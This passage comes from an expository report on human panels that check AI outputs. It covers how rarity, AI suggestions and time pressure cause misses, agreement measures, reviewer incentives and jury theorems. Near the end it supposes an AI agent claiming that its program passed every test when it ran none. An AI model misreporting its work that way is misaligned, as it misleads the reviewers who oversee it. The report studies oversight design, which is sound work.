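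Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. When targets were rare, people showed no clear change in their ability to tell them from everything else, but they wanted more evidence before saying yes. This shift towards saying no was large, at about 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

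Neither expertise nor time limits made a significant difference to the effect. There is therefore no good evidence that hurrying people makes them worse at catching rare targets in particular, but experiments with strict deadlines often use simpler displays, which could have hidden a difference.

Most of this research uses still pictures. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) used something more like a live stream. Participants watched 24 shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key when they saw a particular letter. When the letter appeared in only 10% of the six-second periods, they caught it 37.3% of the time. Rarity explains only part of the low rate. Averaged over moving and still displays, people found 48.4% of targets when targets appeared in 40% of periods and 43.5% when they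 appeared in 10%. Movement made a bigger difference, as people found 40.2% of targets in moving displays and 51.6% in still ones. Maps of where people found the targets suggest that they watched the middle of the moving display and waited for shapes to drift past.

A particular kind of harm can also be rare even when harmful items as a whole are not. Mitroff and Biggs studied this with data from a smartphone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. So a panel that reliably spots insults might still miss the one answer in a thousand that explains how to make a poison.

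### Rare targets and panels

Rarity pushes everyone on a panel towards the same mistake, so adding reviewers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of up to seven students missed more than individuals did. If each reviewer independently has a chance p of catching a cell, a majority of three catches it with probability

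p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.489, a panel of three catches 48.4% of the cancerous cells and a panel of seven 47.6%. When 25% of the cells were cancerous, students caught more than half of them and larger panels did better, as one would hope.

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The app mixed in test images and told people the right answer after each one. When cancerous cells also made up 20% of the test images, individual users missed about 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells, and panels of nine giving yes-or-no answers missed 28%. Raising the share to 50% in only the test images reduced misses and increased false alarms.

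The more effective remedy was to ask people how likely it was that a cell was cancerous, and then correct the answers. With test images at 20%, the panels' average estimates were much too low. Roughly three quarters of the cells in one group were cancerous, although the panels had put the chance at between 29 and 43%. The researchers used the test images to fit a correction,

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β,

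where p is the original estimate, f is the corrected one, and α and β are numbers that make the estimates match the known answers as well as possible. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, for example, an estimate of 30% becomes 56%, and a "no" becomes a "yes". Correcting first each person's estimates and then the panel's average cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%.

This correction would delay a real-time panel very little, since software can apply it instantly. But it needs test items that resemble the real ones, and an operator can't supply examples of a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Planting test items to keep reviewers alert has the same limitation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that known targets followed by feedback reduced misses, but mostly for the kind of target the researchers had planted.

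Other remedies have worked less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

Feedback can cause the problem as well as relieve it. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, used more than 300,000 judgements by 803 DiagnosUs users, who decided whether pictures of skin showed a cancer or a harmless mole. When the app told people after every picture whether they were right, they missed more cancers when 20% of the pictures showed one than when 50% did. When the app gave no feedback, rarity had no significant effect. Presumably people learned from the feedback that cancers were rare. Epping's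 students got no feedback during the main experiment, but the researchers had told them the proportion of cancerous cells in advance.

Without feedback, people sometimes broaden a category as examples of it become rarer. In one experiment, people started to call purplish dots blue as blue dots became rarer. A panel could likewise become stricter about mild rudeness as serious abuse became rare.

Nobody seems to have tested for the rare-target effect among content moderators. The study of online communities found that moderators removed one in twenty rule-breaking comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020, but they may never have seen most of the comments they left up. Rarity probably affected Periscope's juries less than it would affect a panel that checks everything, because the juries judged only comments that a viewer had reported.

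### Following the AI's suggestion

When people check AI output, they often see the AI's answer before forming their own. An operator may also try to save time by showing them a warning from monitoring software. Several recent experiments measured how much such suggestions sway people, and two also varied how much time people had.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, participants saw a simulated face-recognition system's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice improved accuracy most when people had seen the faces for only 2 seconds. People who had its advice were still less accurate on average than the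 system alone, and at every viewing time its wrong verdicts made their answers less accurate.

The system made only six mistakes in 78 pairs, so the evidence on how people handle its errors is limited. The faces were also gone before the advice appeared, and participants could not look at them again. Reviewers who can still see an AI's text might be better at resisting a bad suggestion.

Experts are not immune either. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved the estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases its bad advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger. The researchers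 measured reliance on the AI as

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|),

where I is the expert's initial estimate, A the AI's and F the final one. An expert who starts at 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5. Scores were significantly higher under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree, and in some of them hurried people relied on automation less.

People also accept wrong answers in studies that did not set out to hurry them. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged a chatbot's answers to reasoning questions. The answers were 42 to 150 words long, and the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the fifteen. Participants rejected an estimated 25% of the wrong answers when these were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. They would have caught half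 by guessing. With so few questions, the advantage of medium length may be due to chance, but the overall rate is poor for texts that take well under a minute to read.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Of those who saw the model's suggestions, 77% adopted them when they were right and 61% when they were wrong. Crowd workers may be easier to mislead than people who know the subject. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, when an AI had mislabelled a question, experienced tutors were wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for workers recruited through the online study site Prolific.

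People did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where they checked court filings against a list of legal requirements with an AI's help. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations and gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. Checking a document against a definite list is probably easier than deciding whether an open-ended answer is harmful, so a panel might do better with specific questions than with "Is this acceptable?"

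More time seems to help people resist a wrong suggestion. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more of an AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice. In *PaperTrail* (2026), participants had about twenty minutes to work with AI-written answers about research papers, and more than half said lack of time was an obstacle to checking them. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

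If all the reviewers on a panel see the same suggestion, their votes are no longer independent. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers of AI-generated video advertisements accepted 75% of the faults that an AI had found in the pictured products, but only 46% of those findings matched labels that people had given without seeing them. The findings also made reviewers more alike. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when both worked without the AI, but with its findings marked 59% of scenes as faulty, close to the other reviewers' 64%. Five votes for the AI's suggestion may therefore contain little more information than the suggestion itself. An operator can avoid much of this by collecting the votes before showing any machine's opinion, though this slows the reviewers down.

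### Reading speed and writing speed

A person who reads 240 words a minute needs just over two minutes to read a 500-word answer. A model that writes 50 words a second finishes it in ten seconds. If that model ran continuously and five people had to read each answer, the operator would need about 63 people reading at all times.

People can review text faster if they only need the gist. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, unhurried reviewers took 14.33 seconds to decide whether a 105-word article was about a given topic, or about 440 words a minute. When reviewers had only two seconds per article, or more than 3,000 words a minute, they still caught 81% of the relevant articles. But recognizing that an article is about housing is much easier than noticing that one of its figures is wrong.

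In a chat, the reviewers only have to stay ahead of the user. If a reviewer and the user start reading together at the same speed, they reach a dangerous sentence at the same moment, and the reviewer still has to decide what to do about it. Holding the answer back for ten or fifteen seconds gives the reviewer a head start. A head start doesn't work when an agent passes text to another program, which can act on all 500 words at once.

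Checking a claim takes longer than reading it. Participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people judge an AI model's claims, spent a median of seven minutes on each question, and the researchers thought even this might have been too little. Many of the successful participants questioned the model until it contradicted itself, which a panel with 15 seconds to vote can't do.

When people are short of time, reading may be the first thing they give up. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes teams that produced material with AI tools faster than they could assess it together. One team complained that it had "no time to consume AI generated results". Another decided about half an hour in to design its experiment without AI, because it could not have recovered from a mistake by then. The study relied on participants' accounts and incomplete records, so it can't show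 how much of the AI's output went unread.

### Strain on reviewers

Hurried reviewing may not feel much harder, at least for a short time. Krishna and colleagues asked 200 people to rate their workload on a standard questionnaire, and the average was 62.4 for the fast method and 58.5 for the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance. However, each task had only 100 items, so the ratings are little evidence about a full shift. Becker and colleagues cite many experiments in which people who watch a display for occasional targets get worse at it over time.

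Disturbing material adds another kind of strain. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites earlier research on the psychological toll of moderation, and warns that doing more of it may also bias people's judgement of what they see. Blurring pictures might protect moderators. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018) proposed an experiment to test whether blurring would make the work easier to bear without making moderators less accurate, but did not yet have results. In a real-time panel, blurring could also slow voting, since a reviewer who can't tell what a blurred picture shows has to uncover it first.

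## What agreement between reviewers shows

Operators rarely know the right verdict on a new item, so they usually check reviewers by whether they agree with one another. The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. When nearly every item is harmless, even poor reviewers score high, because two people who approve almost everything will agree almost all the time.

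### Allowing for chance

Suppose two reviewers look at the same 10,000 items. Each flags 200 of them (2%), but their flags overlap on only 50 (0.5%). Each therefore flags 150 items that the other approves, and both approve the remaining 9,650. They agree on 9,700 items, or 97%.

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement two people would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer flagged the same number of items at random. In the example, both would flag an item 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time and both would approve it 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time, so pₑ is 0.9608. Kappa is then (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. If each reviewer had flagged half the items and they still agreed on 97%, kappa would be 0.94.

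Gaps like this occur in practice. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people graded students' written answers. On one criterion they were unanimous on 93% of the answers, but a chance-corrected measure of their agreement was only 0.15. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares AI models acting as safety reviewers, reports percentage agreement alongside chance-corrected figures, because the corrected figures can be low when one label dominates, even if the judges usually agree.

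At least for a veto, the low kappa reflects real disagreement about what to flag, not just a quirk of the formula. When one of the two reviewers in the example flags an item, the other flags it only one time in four. The 97% agreement comes almost entirely from items that neither flagged.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers. *Fleiss's kappa* extends this to larger panels by counting the pairs of reviewers who agree. When five reviewers split three to two, four of the ten pairs agree (three in the majority and one in the minority), so agreement on that item is 40%. The average over all items is pₒ, and pₑ is the sum of the squares of each verdict's share of all votes.

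*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between reviewers of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement between verdicts drawn at random from the whole collection. Alpha can handle missing votes, and on a five-point scale it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as larger than one between 4 and 5. All three measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and they fall below 0 when reviewers of the same item disagree more than chance would predict.

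### How much reviewers agree

*Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects earlier results for Wikipedia comments, hate speech and tweets. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) calculated agreement for 107,620 social media comments, each labeled by five people.

*Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how three pairs of reviewers judged chatbot replies on several questions, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people check chatbot replies against specific rules. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues asked 637 people about AI-generated pictures.

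| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of Wikipedia discussion pages | Whether a comment was toxic | alpha 0.5 |
| Researchers who knew the definition of hate speech | Hate speech | alpha 0.38 |
| Reviewers of tweets, some of whom had suffered online harassment | Toxicity on a four-point scale | Fleiss's kappa 0.25 |
| A pool of 17,280 people | Whether a social media comment was at least slightly toxic | 64.1% |
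| Three pairs of reviewers | Whether a chatbot had refused outright | kappa 0.74 to 0.82 |
| The same pairs | Whether it had given unsafe help | kappa 0.49 to 0.61 |
| The same pairs | A five-point rating of its reply | kappa 0.16 to 0.50 |
| Six people, two for each reply | Whether a chatbot's reply broke a specific rule | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| 637 people, 20 to 30 or more for each picture | How harmful an AI-generated picture was | 0.24, corrected for chance |

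The 64.1% agreement on social media comments is less impressive than it looks, because with two possible verdicts, people voting at random in the same proportions as the reviewers would agree at least half the time. Kappa for those comments therefore cannot be above about 0.28. The figure for pictures is probably lower than it would be for ordinary output, since Rastogi and colleagues chose pictures because they had divided earlier reviewers.

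Reviewers agreed much more about whether a chatbot had refused, or had broken a particular rule, than about how bad something was. This favours asking a panel a narrow yes-or-no question. But reviewers who check only for listed faults may pass a reply with an unlisted one.

### Whether a jury repeats its verdict

The same panel can also reach different decisions on similar cases. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) tested this by bringing the same group back to judge a similar case, with pseudonyms changed so that members did not realise they had worked together before. Groups that discussed their cases were as consistent as individuals, partly because of polarization, in which discussion strengthened whatever opinion the majority held at the start. Consistency fell when the researchers combined people's opinions without discussion.

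According to JD Supra, a website for legal articles, the experiment involved 1,403 participants and 259 trials. Groups that talked were consistent about 63% of the time, compared with about 46% for combined votes. The cases were similar but not identical, so these figures don't show how often a jury would repeat its verdict on the same comment.

Periscope's juries voted without talking, and a 15-second panel would have to do the same, which could make close verdicts unstable. Suppose each reviewer, shown the same item again, would repeat their vote 80% of the time, independently of the others. A panel of five that voted 5–0 would reach the same verdict again 94% of the time. After a 4–1 vote the figure is 85%, and after a 3–2 vote it is only 65%, lower than the 80% for a single reviewer. An operator could therefore treat 3–2 as undecided and send the item to someone with more time.

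### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers may disagree because someone was careless, because the content or the rule is ambiguous, or because they have different values. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate such causes. They write the label that reviewer i gives to item j on occasion t as

Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

The true answer is μⱼ, and the other terms are errors. βⱼ comes from the difficulty of the item, ρᵢ from a reviewer's lasting habits or lack of knowledge, and σᵢⱼₜ from temporary lapses, such as those caused by tiredness. If an operator averages the answers of n randomly chosen reviewers, ρ and σ tend to cancel out, and their typical effect on the average shrinks with the square root of n, so nine reviewers reduce it to a third. But βⱼ is the same for everyone, so it remains however many reviewers answer. Chew and colleagues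 also consider tasks in which μ itself varies from person to person. They tested the model on labels for whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence of all these kinds of variation.

Adding reviewers can therefore correct for carelessness, provided their lapses don't coincide, but removing careless reviewers is cheaper. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 Americans to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers discarded the work of 19 for reasons such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Another check is to show someone the same item twice, since a person who changes their answer has probably either made a mistake or found the item hard to decide.

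Adding reviewers can show that a comment is ambiguous, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label just under 3,000 Reddit comments, shown in their original conversations. Many of the apparent disagreements were defensible readings of the same comment. A panel of fifty would measure the split over such a comment more precisely than a panel of five, but it would still be split. A clearer rule or more of the surrounding conversation may help. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of research on online toxicity, likewise distinguishes disagreement inherent in the subject from disagreement that a better-designed task could remove.

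*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear case of disagreement over values. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, three psychiatrists used eight five-point scales to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.147 overall. Krippendorff advises against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67.

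On the scale for how well a reply made the chatbot's limits clear, alpha was −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while another gave 3s, 4s and 5s. The first said in an interview that a reply needed to remind users they were talking to an AI and not a professional to get a high score. The second was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Alpha can fall below zero in such a case because two scores for the same reply always come from different people, while two scores drawn at random sometimes come from the same person, whose scores tend to be alike.

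Asking a hundred more psychiatrists would show how the profession divides on this question, but not which standard a chatbot should meet. If the operator required the reminder in every reply, reviewers would probably agree on whether a reply contained it, but the operator would have adopted the strict psychiatrist's standard.

The psychiatrists differed most over replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where the average deviation was about 0.60 of a point, and least over replies about attention-deficit disorder, where it was 0.46. A study of three people can't show how common such divisions are, but it shows that professional training and a shared scoring guide don't always prevent them.

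### Differences between groups

Some differences follow age, sex or ethnicity. Rastogi and colleagues recruited people in 30 groups defined by all three. A woman's rating of a picture was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black and White reviewers, and only 0.503 for the youngest and oldest. The gaps between the sexes and between ethnic groups narrowed when people estimated how harmful *others* would find the picture.

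These differences are small, so a reviewer's group is a weak predictor of that person's vote, but they can still change a panel's verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five from one group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black reviewers would probably have flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panels passed, depending on the group.

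Studies of text have found similar patterns. *Modeling subjectivity* cites work in which African American and LGBTQ reviewers rated online comments as more toxic than other people did. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes research in which men rated AI replies as less toxic than women did, while conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the replies than liberal and White participants did.

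The choice of measure can also affect which group appears to agree most. In the DICES study, Latino reviewers agreed with each other most on a measure that corrects for chance, but White reviewers were the most likely to choose their group's most common answer.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

The usual practice is to treat disagreement as noise and remove it by majority vote. That works well when the disagreement comes from carelessness. Gordon and colleagues object that on questions such as what counts as harassment, a majority vote also means ignoring some people's opinions, usually without anyone having chosen to do so. They cite a finding that a toxicity filter that scores 0.95 against majority verdicts (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) scores only 0.73 when the test takes account of people outside the majority.

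Both views can be right about the same set of votes. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that mistakes and real differences of opinion can occur together. Disagreement can also be useful to an operator who doesn't care whose values prevail. *Venire* (2024) describes a system for Reddit moderators that predicts which cases they would disagree about. In a test on a large set of toxicity labels, sending a third of the cases to a panel improved consistency nearly as much as sending all of them.

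Gordon and colleagues propose a method called *jury learning*, which makes the choice of reviewers explicit. Software learns from past labels how each person in a large pool tends to judge comments. The operator then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, or extra Black women for comments about a Black woman. The software draws matching people from the pool, predicts how each would score the new comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median result.

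Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original pool would have supplied. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. On a scale from 0 to 4, the software's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional classifier that gives one answer for everybody.

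The 14% shows that a jury's composition matters, but there was no independent standard for judging whether the new verdicts were better. An operator who can choose the jury can also choose one that will approve the product. Gordon and colleagues themselves describe the method as progress in the hands of a "well-intentioned actor".

Jury learning is fast enough for real-time use because nobody votes, but this also means no person looks at the new item. Predictions based on old comments may be poor when an AI system fails in a new way. A live panel could apply the same principle by reserving seats for the people a decision affects. "It really matters who you ask if something should be allowed," Gordon told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research. For an insult, that probably means including members of the group it targets. To judge whether a command will delete a customer's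 files, the panel needs people who understand the command.

### Agreement without accuracy

When a question has a right answer, disagreement between reviewers sets a minimum for their error rate. If two reviewers give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong, so two people who disagree on 36% of items have an average error rate of at least 18%. High agreement doesn't show that the error rate is low, because two reviewers who approve everything will agree on every item and still miss all the ones they should have rejected.

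The DICES study compared its large crowd with experts in online safety. One expert labelled each conversation and five others checked the label. The crowd's majority differed from the experts on 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The researchers had aimed for a sample in which half the conversations were unsafe. If the experts labelled half of them unsafe, the crowd missed about three fifths of those.

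A crowd of 104 people judged every conversation, spending a median of two minutes on each, so neither a small panel nor haste explains the gap. The crowd may have overlooked things, but it may also have had a different idea of what is unsafe. The experts wrote guidelines for reviewers as part of their job, and the questions covered matters such as promoting a brand, which an ordinary person might not consider unsafe.

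Experts can share blind spots too. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, two automatic filters and a majority of reviewers trained in safety policy all passed 307 of the 450 pictures in the bias category. Compared with the more varied crowd, they missed a large share of the biased pictures, so their agreement gave little assurance in that category. Shared mistakes also limit what a majority vote can achieve, as they did with the students who missed cancerous cells.

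### Rewarding reviewers for agreeing

Some systems push reviewers towards agreement, as the majority-based scores that Mridha and colleagues proposed would do. Suppose a panel of five reviews 50 videos, ten of which contain a coded insult that only two members recognise. Everyone agrees about the other 40. The three who miss the insult score 100%, and the two who spot it score 80%. If the platform weights votes by these scores, the mistaken side wins by 3 to 1.6 instead of 3 to 2. If the platform drops the low scorers, the remaining three unanimously miss the insult.

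Paying reviewers to match one another creates a similar problem. The simplest scheme, which *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls "output agreement", pays a reviewer whenever their answer matches that of another reviewer chosen at random. The two reviewers who each flagged 2% of items would be paid for 97% of them. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would match either of them 98% of the time and earn slightly more. If every reviewer did this, they would all agree on every item and receive full pay.

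Economists have tried to design payments that avoid this outcome. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that under early schemes, reviewers could earn more by all giving uninformative answers than by being honest. Under a later scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh, no strategy paid more than honesty, but *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that one dishonest strategy paid just as much.

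The same work describes an experiment on Mechanical Turk in which people answered truthfully more often for a fixed fee than under payments that depended on other people's answers. But the task took almost no effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty could pay, so the result may not carry over to real reviewing.

### Test items with known answers

Test items with answers the operator already knows avoid this circularity, because a reviewer can score well on them while disagreeing with everyone else. Mridha and colleagues include such tests alongside their majority score. In the example of the coded insult, a few test videos containing it would identify the two people who were right. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) argues mathematically that adding payments for matching colleagues can make matters worse. In the schemes it analyses, keeping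 reviewers honest takes at least as many checks against known answers as in a simpler scheme that uses only those checks.

Measuring one reviewer's recall takes a fair number of test items. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 harmful test items has an estimated recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The test items also have to appear among ordinary work at a realistic rate. If they are too common, recall will look better than it is, because reviewers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the rare-target effect).

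Someone has to supply the test's answers, and any mistake in them becomes a mistake in the scores. If the policy-trained reviewers in the picture study had written the answers, people would have lost marks for noticing bias that those reviewers missed. The psychiatrists' question about a chatbot's limits had no agreed answer to use.

Test items can't cover a new kind of failure until someone finds it, so a reviewer can pass every test and still miss that failure each time it appears. Someone might find it by running a program that a panel approved, or by giving specialists plenty of time to check a random sample of approved outputs.

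## When a majority vote is right and when it is wrong

Periscope's juries decided by majority, and the video panels that Mridha and colleagues proposed would do the same. The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to 1785, when the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about when groups are more reliable than their members. Panels that veto AI outputs often fail to meet the theorem's conditions. Even if a panel meets them, most of its vetoes can be wrong when harmful outputs are rare.

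### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct whatever the panel decides. Every reviewer answers, and each has the same chance p of being right, which is above one half. Reviewers must also be independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. For an odd number of reviewers n, the chance that the majority is right is

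P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. With five reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, the sum has three parts:

- exactly three are right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048
- exactly four are right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- all five are right: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

The total is 0.942. The panel's accuracy rises towards 100% as more reviewers join, much as a coin that favours heads will almost certainly land heads more often than tails over enough tosses.

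The same arithmetic makes a panel's majority vote less accurate than its individual members when they are more often wrong than right, as happened when students voted on cancerous cells. If a chatbot supports a false claim with an invented but plausible study, and only 45% of reviewers recognize the claim as false, the majority will probably accept it.

| Reviewers | Panel accuracy if each is right 80% of the time | Panel accuracy if each is right 45% of the time |
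|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 43% |
| 5 | 94% | 41% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 35% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 16% |

A reviewer's average accuracy can hide items that fool most reviewers. Suppose reviewers are right 84% of the time on ordinary items, but one item in ten is deceptive and fools 55% of them. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but a panel of five is right 91% of the time, instead of the 94% it would reach if each reviewer were right 80% of the time on every item. A panel of 15 reaches 93%, and a panel of 101 drops to 92%. A very large panel would be right 90% of the time, because it would get every ordinary item right and every deceptive one wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the general rule that the accuracy of a huge panel approaches the share of cases in which its members are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share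 in which they are guessing.

For a veto to work, reviewers need to be better than chance on harmful items and on safe ones separately. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, but a panel of such reviewers never stops anything. The students had this problem, since their overall accuracy was well above one half.

The theorem also does not apply when a question has no correct answer, as in the psychiatrists' dispute over how plainly a chatbot must state its limits.

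### Shared mistakes

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several causes, including shared evidence, shared ways of thinking and conditions such as noise or heat. Members of a real-time panel see the same few seconds of video or the same paragraph under the same time pressure, perhaps with the same warning from monitoring software.

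A simple model gives an idea of the damage. Suppose that 30% of the time all five reviewers follow one common impression, which is right 80% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. The panel's accuracy is then

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.942 = 0.90.

With unlimited reviewers, the 0.942 becomes 1 and the total becomes 0.94. The remaining 6% (0.3 × 0.2) are the cases in which everyone follows a wrong impression, so adding reviewers doesn't reduce them.

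How well a large panel does depends on whether people follow the impression together or separately. In a standard model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, each voter separately has a probability π of copying an "opinion leader". *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². When π is 0.3, the correlation is 0.09, compared with 0.3 when everyone follows at once. A panel of five is right about 90% of the time in both cases, but a large panel can recover from the leader's mistakes if its members copy separately. When the leader is wrong, each reviewer still has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% chance of being right, so a panel of 101 is right about 98% of the time overall.

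This works only while π stays below Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is a voter's chance of voting for the right answer minus their chance of voting for the wrong one. Here Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the limit is 0.375. Above that, most reviewers are wrong whenever the leader is, and a very large panel is no better than the leader alone.

Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, helped to show that large groups can still do well if the average correlation between votes is low enough. According to Karge's survey, Pivato later put a similar limit on average covariance, while Kaniovski worked out which patterns of correlation make a jury better or worse. Dietrich (2008) is more pessimistic and argues that no single way of defining the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions at once. To make votes independent, one has to compare only cases in which the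 common influences are identical. But some of those cases will mislead most people into the wrong answer.

In Dietrich and List's (2004) *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, a larger jury gets better at interpreting the evidence, but its accuracy can never exceed the chance that the evidence points to the truth. Evidence can be misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and the first ten jurors had voted "not guilty", you would infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way.

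If an AI agent reports that its program passed every test when it ran no tests, five reviewers who see only the report all rely on the same misleading evidence. An operator could improve accuracy more by showing one reviewer the test log and another the program than by adding five more people who see only the report. This takes longer to set up, and some reviewers would need technical knowledge.

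### How many independent votes a panel contains

A formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors. Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.3 independent votes. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that however large the panel, the number can't exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand reviewers are worth about ten. The formula measures how much the split of votes varies, and converts only roughly into accuracy. In the common-impression model, an unlimited panel has an n_eff of 3.3 but is right as often as five independent reviewers.

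*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations in panels of nine AI models. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. On one set of 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

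People did better. Kohli estimated that ten human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies that a panel of five people is worth three to four such votes. This estimate is probably too high for a real-time panel, because Kohli drew the human answers from the same 100 people whose majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would not count as a mistake.

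### False vetoes when harm is rare

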